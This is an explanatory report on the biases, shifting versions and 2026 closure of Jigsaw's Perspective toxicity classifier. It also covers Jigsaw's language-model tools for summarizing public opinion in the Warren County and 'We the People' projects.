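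The labeled collections contained much offensive language, and one of them was collected by searching for terms from a hate speech database. This may explain the stronger correlations there. The average effect in ordinary tweets seems to be small, though it could be larger among the few tweets that score above a threshold.

Some of the bias probably comes from the people who label the data. When Sap and colleagues told crowd workers that a tweet was likely in African American English, the workers were less inclined to say it could offend someone. Their average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

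Perspective tended to score German text higher than its English translation. Nogara and colleagues submitted more than a million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines to Perspective, then submitted English translations of them. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Machine translation, which can soften insults, is unlikely to explain the gap, because Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation. On average, four times as many tweets would have crossed a moderation threshold in German as in English.

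A technical fault seems more likely to explain the high German scores than unusual rudeness among Germans. A handful of exact scores recurred so often that they made up more than 10% of the German results, a pattern absent from other languages. Nogara and colleagues looked for a cause in particular words and in letters such as "ü" but did not find one, and they had no access to the model. They point to earlier studies that may have mistaken this fault for a real difference between countries, including one that ranked deutschland.de as the second most toxic domain on the far-right platform Dissenter.

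Perspective also gave low scores to some abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also report that Perspective was poor at detecting antisemitism, political incivility and implied hate speech. Jigsaw designed the score to measure toxicity, so some of these studies tested it on something it wasn't built to detect. In a test on a representative day of tweets, Perspective still detected hate speech better than the models academics had built for that purpose.

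### A research standard that kept changing

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers compared it with other classifiers in 83 of them, used it to grade the output of language models in 61, to study online conversation in 50, and to filter language models' training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages. Once it became the standard, using it made new studies look comparable with earlier ones.

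The studies were less comparable than they looked, because Jigsaw retrained its models without giving them version numbers or announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. Researchers give these openings to a language model to see whether it continues them with something toxic. The collection's creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues submitted the same texts in February 2023, about 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic openings, although their totals of 21,744 and 11,676 give 46%.

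Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. But researchers cannot fairly compare a language model scored in 2020 with one scored in 2023, even if the later scores are more accurate.

The same problem affected HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that ranked 37 language models. Its organizers had scored each model's output when they added the model, using the version of Perspective running at the time. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored output. The results changed for 13 models, and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although the share of its output counted as toxic fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

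Hartmann and colleagues see a further danger when developers use Perspective both to build a language model and to test it. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, for example, have scored training text with Perspective and removed what it flagged. If Perspective scores African American English too high, the filter removes too much of it and the model learns less about the dialect. Testing the finished model with Perspective will not reveal the loss. A model that never produces the dialect may even do better, because the test has the same error as the filter.

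Some researchers also used Perspective's scores both to train methods for making language models less toxic and to judge whether those methods worked. Improvement on such a test shows that the output agrees more with Perspective, but only human judges can determine whether people would find it less toxic. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this circularity is qualitative, so the size of the effect is unknown.

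The published criticism of Perspective does not show that it was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw released training data, descriptions of its models and tests of the models for bias, and it held a public competition to reduce that bias, so critics had a great deal to examine. Companies that publish less may have tools with the same faults or worse ones.

### The closure and the possible replacements

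Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explained in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI had advanced, that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area" and that its own mission was changing. The announcement contains no usage figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim about demand. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or extra capacity in February 2026 and is not offering to help users move to another service.

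Websites can switch to another classifier, as Discourse staff have advised their users to do. They will need to choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different on another tool. The loss is more permanent for researchers, who from January will be unable to rescore old texts with Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues had recommended doing this whenever new results were compared with those of an earlier study.

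Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and published an archive of scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers can use the archive to study Perspective's biases or to compare a new classifier with it. They cannot use it to score new texts or to recover the older versions of Perspective used in earlier papers.

The group also asked Jigsaw to release its models and labeling guidelines, which would let outsiders investigate problems such as the German scores. They suggested that Jigsaw could fund a successor or hand the project to someone else, as Meta did with Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that it transferred to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022. Jigsaw does not appear to have responded publicly.

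The main alternatives share some of Perspective's weaknesses. Detoxify covers seven languages and is open-source, so researchers can keep a fixed version of it. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and they warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw could with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download. They take a written policy as part of their instructions, so a website can set its own definition of abuse, but studies that word their policies differently may not be comparable.

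Hartmann and colleagues want a successor with fixed versions and a score that reflects how much people agree about a comment. Neither requires a technical breakthrough, since the Wikipedia classifier of 2016 already predicted the share of people who would consider a comment an attack, and software developers routinely number their versions. Funding is the harder problem, because language changes and someone has to keep testing and updating the classifier long after a typical research grant runs out.

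## Using language models to gather and summarise public opinion

Perspective API scored comments one at a time, but Jigsaw's newer tools analyze whole conversations. Officials and pollsters can use them to learn what thousands of people think without reading everything they wrote. Jigsaw has tried these tools in two large projects. "What Could BG Be?" collected ideas for the future of Warren County, Kentucky, in early 2025, and "We the People" gathered Americans' views on freedom and equality later that year.

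### How "What Could BG Be?" worked

Warren County, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 people, and the local chamber of commerce projects 233,000 by 2050, according to the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Doug Gorman, who heads the county government as judge executive, had brought together about 100 local leaders to plan for this growth, but he wanted to hear from more of the public. Ordinary meetings were little help. In *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people find common ground*, Woodruff and Carlson quote him as saying that 23 people might come to a town hall and 20 of them would be unhappy.

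Jigsaw and a local consultancy, Innovation Engine, helped the county set up a website with a single open question about what people wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants.

The website collected answers through Polis, an open-source platform run by the nonprofit Computational Democracy Project. People posted short statements and voted to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They could not reply to each other, so they expressed disagreement through votes instead of arguments.

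After the conversation closed, the design studio Polygraph used Jigsaw's Sensemaker to turn the results into a public report. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, Sensemaker sends the statements to a language model, by default Google's Gemini. The model lists the topics and subtopics, then sorts the statements into them. It then describes up to five themes in each subtopic and condenses this material into an overview.

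Sensemaker uses only the votes to calculate which statements have the clearest agreement or disagreement, and the language model only summarizes them. Citations let readers look up each statement and its votes. The overview is based on the themes, not the votes, so an idea that many people proposed can be prominent there even if most voters disagreed with it.

Sensemaker leaves out statements with fewer than 20 votes, so that two early votes in favor are not mistaken for broad support. But if 16 of 20 people agree with a statement, support in the wider group could still plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, even if the 20 are a random sample. The average idea in Warren County received about 263 votes, which would narrow the range to 75–84% with the same share agreeing, though ideas posted late may have had far fewer votes.

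When Jigsaw ran the analysis more than once, it assigned statements to the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, repeating the analysis would put nearly 400 of Warren County's 3,940 ideas under different topics. Jigsaw also checked the summaries for invented content, by hand and automatically. The documentation gives no error rate, although Jigsaw said it aimed to publish its results.

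### Who took part and how far they agreed

According to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*, 7,890 people voted 1,034,868 times. Each person voted on average about 131 times, covering about 3% of the ideas. The typical participant probably judged fewer, because a few enthusiasts can raise the average. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) notes that most people on Polis do not vote on most statements. Different people therefore judged each idea, so a gap of a few percentage points between two ideas means little.

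Participants amounted to about 5% of the county's population, though some may have lived elsewhere. The organizers often put participation at one in ten Bowling Green residents, but that figure compares participants from the whole county with the population of the city alone, about 76,000. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the project "the largest town hall in United States history", which treats a month of visits to a website as one meeting. Still, turnout was hundreds of times what Gorman was used to.

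The organizers worked hard to reach people who avoid meetings. In an interview for TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), Green said Jigsaw's researchers took residents to civic events to find out what put them off. One student had assumed that only lawyers went to planning meetings. The campaign translated its material into nine languages and advertised in churches and international supermarkets and at basketball games.

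This probably attracted a broader group than a town hall does, but people still chose whether to take part, and having many participants does not correct for that. If supporters of growth were twice as likely as opponents to visit the website, 8,000 votes would be as skewed as 80.

More than half of the ideas received at least 80% agreement from the people who voted on them. Popular proposals included protecting historic buildings and adding more specialist medical care so that patients would not have to drive to Nashville. The participants proposed the ideas themselves, so the organizers had not selected them for their popularity.

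But residents voted on the website without being asked what they would give up to get what they wanted. A resident could vote for more housing, more parks and more protected farmland without deciding which should get the land. Woodruff and Carlson noted that some of the priorities were in tension. Planners can learn from the votes which proposals will meet little resistance in principle, but not which ones residents would still support if they knew what they would have to give up.

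### What the county did with the results

Local leaders liked the report. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, 90% of those surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted, and they estimated that the software had saved them an average of 28 days of work. The guide does not give the number of leaders who answered. Apolitical reported that 83% of participants believed the exercise would lead to a better plan.

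In March 2025, Gorman hoped to have the strategic plan largely finished by the end of the year, Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported. A year later he was still presenting draft conclusions, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *Gorman talks tech, entrepreneurship* (2026). The project delivered the plan to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

That document is the basis for a new comprehensive plan, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The plan will set the county's strategy for land use and development for more than 20 years. The commission said in its *Reflection on 2025* that it would seek more public input and finish the plan by the end of 2027.

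The most concrete outcome so far is the county's request for federal funding to redevelop the riverfront. Gorman said redevelopment had emerged as a clear priority, and the county applied on that basis, Apolitical reported. The county might have applied anyway, but officials did use the results to make their case. Decisions about where developers may build will be a harder test, because they will leave some residents worse off.

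### How "We the People" produced its statements

Jigsaw ran "We the People" with the Napolitan Institute, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded in 2024. Unlike the Kentucky project, it recruited and paid its participants. According to Power 107's *AI polling*, the recruitment firm Rep Data chose them to reflect the country's mix of sex, age, race and political affiliation. In Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026), Rasmussen put the number of participants at 2,409, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. Payment and quotas bring in people who would never visit a civic website, but only if they are willing to complete three rounds of an online survey.

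The rounds took place over about five weeks in September and October 2025. Participants first answered broad questions, and the software wrote a follow-up question based on each person's answer (Berkness, 2025, *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary*). Participants then read what other people had written. They also voted on propositions that a language model had written from participants' answers.

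The conversation produced more than 1.6 million words in 2,700 hours, according to the Napolitan Institute (2025). That is about 660 words and just over an hour per person. Berkness reported Rasmussen as saying that people often answer a traditional pollster's open-ended question in one to eight words. The method's clearest advantage over an ordinary poll is this extra detail, which includes people's reasons and what they mean by a word such as "freedom".

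Jigsaw has published code for analyzing this kind of survey. The software extracts quotations and scores them for qualities such as reasoning, personal stories and curiosity, whereas Perspective's best-known score measures toxicity. By default, the highest-scoring quotations appear first in the public report. They are probably the most interesting to read, but they may not be typical, because a blunt opinion without a reason or a story will appear lower down even if many people share it.

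The code also includes a simulated jury, which reduces the number of propositions people need to vote on. A language model uses each participant's earlier answers to predict whether that person would agree with each proposition. The software then ranks the propositions to find those "likely to receive broad agreement", which organizers can put to a real vote.

A setting in the code turns on a selection step called "PAV". Jigsaw's instructions do not spell out the abbreviation, but it probably stands for proportional approval voting, a way of choosing several options that together represent as many people as possible. Each person adds 1 to a set's score for the first option in it that they approve of, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the one after that, and so on. The set with the highest total wins:

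score = sum over all people of (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k*)

Here *k* is how many of the set's options a person approves of, and anyone who approves of none adds 0. Suppose 60 people approve of propositions A and B, 40 approve only of C, and only two propositions can be chosen.

| Chosen pair | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 × 1½ = 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A and C | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 100 |

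A simple count of approvals would choose A and B, leaving 40 people with nothing they support. Proportional approval voting would choose either A and C or B and C, which tie. If Jigsaw's software works this way, it gives sizable minorities a place on the list, but only when the model predicts their opinions correctly.

Jigsaw does not appear to have published a test of the jury's accuracy. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication used a similar method to predict how 90 American workers would respond to different minimum wage policies, and found the predictions 85% accurate. This result is encouraging but may not carry over to other subjects or to Jigsaw's software. High accuracy can also be misleading when most people agree. If 85% of participants support a proposition, a program that predicts "agree" for everyone will be 85% accurate without identifying anyone who doesn't support it.

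Jigsaw could test the jury by comparing its predictions with the participants' real votes. It would also need to put a random sample of the propositions the jury rejected to a vote, to detect any good ones among them.

Outsiders cannot yet repeat the analysis in full. Jigsaw says it will soon release the code for reproducing "We the People", but it does not actively maintain the tools it has already published. Development has continued in Cosla's unofficial version, *Sensemaking by Jigsaw*, which can score quotations with either Perspective API or a language model. Only the language model option will work after Perspective closes.

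### Whether the 27 ideals show a consensus

On 23 April 2026, Rasmussen presented a "declaration" of 27 ideals to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. Power 107 reported that most of the ideals were supported by more than 80% of participants. One was that the law should treat everybody alike. Another defined equality as the same opportunity to succeed, "not a guarantee of the same results". Rasmussen concluded that the United States was "a 10-10-80 nation" rather than an evenly divided one.

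The 27 ideals cannot support that conclusion by themselves. Jigsaw designed its method to find propositions that most people would accept, and the declaration included only statements approved in at least two-thirds of congressional districts, so high agreement among them was almost guaranteed. The share of all the original propositions that reached 80% agreement would be more informative.

The district rule is also less demanding than it sounds. Townhall does not explain what counted as a district's approval, but if it meant a majority of five participants, a statement with 60% support in every district would win about 68% of districts, just enough to qualify. Five people are far too few to represent a district of more than 700,000.

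A woman in the audience raised a different objection. She called the statements "very general, feel-good kinds of claims" and wondered where the same people would stand on gun control, immigration and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Rasmussen replied that participants had doubted they would find common ground with anybody and "were shocked at how much" they found. He did not say whether the agreement would extend to the subjects she had named.

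Rasmussen's own polling suggests that the agreement is real but shallow. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported in April that 91% of registered voters agreed with the declaration's opening statement about "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness". An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could therefore find the same consensus without follow-up questions or simulated juries.

A month earlier, Napolitan News Service (2026) had asked voters whether freedom or equality was more important. Overall, 62% chose freedom and 27% equality. Republicans overwhelmingly chose freedom, while Democrats favoured equality by 48% to 41%. The parties were divided over how to rank two of the ideals even when no policy was mentioned.

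Jigsaw had planned a tougher test. Its *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a series of conversations that would include "the most urgent issues of today" and lead to a final declaration in July 2026. Rasmussen's account of the April declaration mentions only the conversation about freedom and equality.

The Napolitan Institute reported that 94% of participants felt represented in the conversation, and Jigsaw reported that nearly 80% better understood other people's views. In *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025), Green said that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40% to 68% after about an hour.

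That is a large increase, but all these figures come from the organizers, and there was no comparison group. Some people might have felt more heard after any survey that paid them and asked for their opinions at length. A trial could test whether the exchange made the difference by assigning some participants to read each other's answers and others only to write their own.

### What facilitators want to keep for people

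Jigsaw's research suggests limits on how far software should take over public discussion. For *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 professional facilitators (people who lead structured group conversations) on six continents. Most wanted AI to make new kinds of conversation possible rather than to save time. The facilitators thought people accept an outcome partly because they have shared the effort of listening, changing their minds and compromising.

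The facilitators made an exception for sorting large amounts of public input, which is how Warren County used Sensemaker. The tool didn't replace a discussion there, since officials would otherwise have had to read thousands of statements themselves. The facilitators also warned that people can feel used when an organizer collects their ideas and does nothing with them, so the county's work on its plan matters more than the speed of the report.

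A simulated jury comes closer to replacing people, because it estimates opinions that nobody has expressed. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues, several of whom worked at Jigsaw, had identified predicted votes and artificial participants as risks and argued for keeping humans involved. "We the People" kept them involved by holding a real vote at the end. But participants could vote only for propositions that reached them, so earlier mistakes could still affect the result.

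The facilitators interviewed by Beacock and Saltz wanted participants to be able to endorse or challenge a language model's summary. They also warned that showing summaries during a discussion could steer it. In Warren County, residents could examine the ideas and votes behind the report, but they did not see the report until voting had closed.
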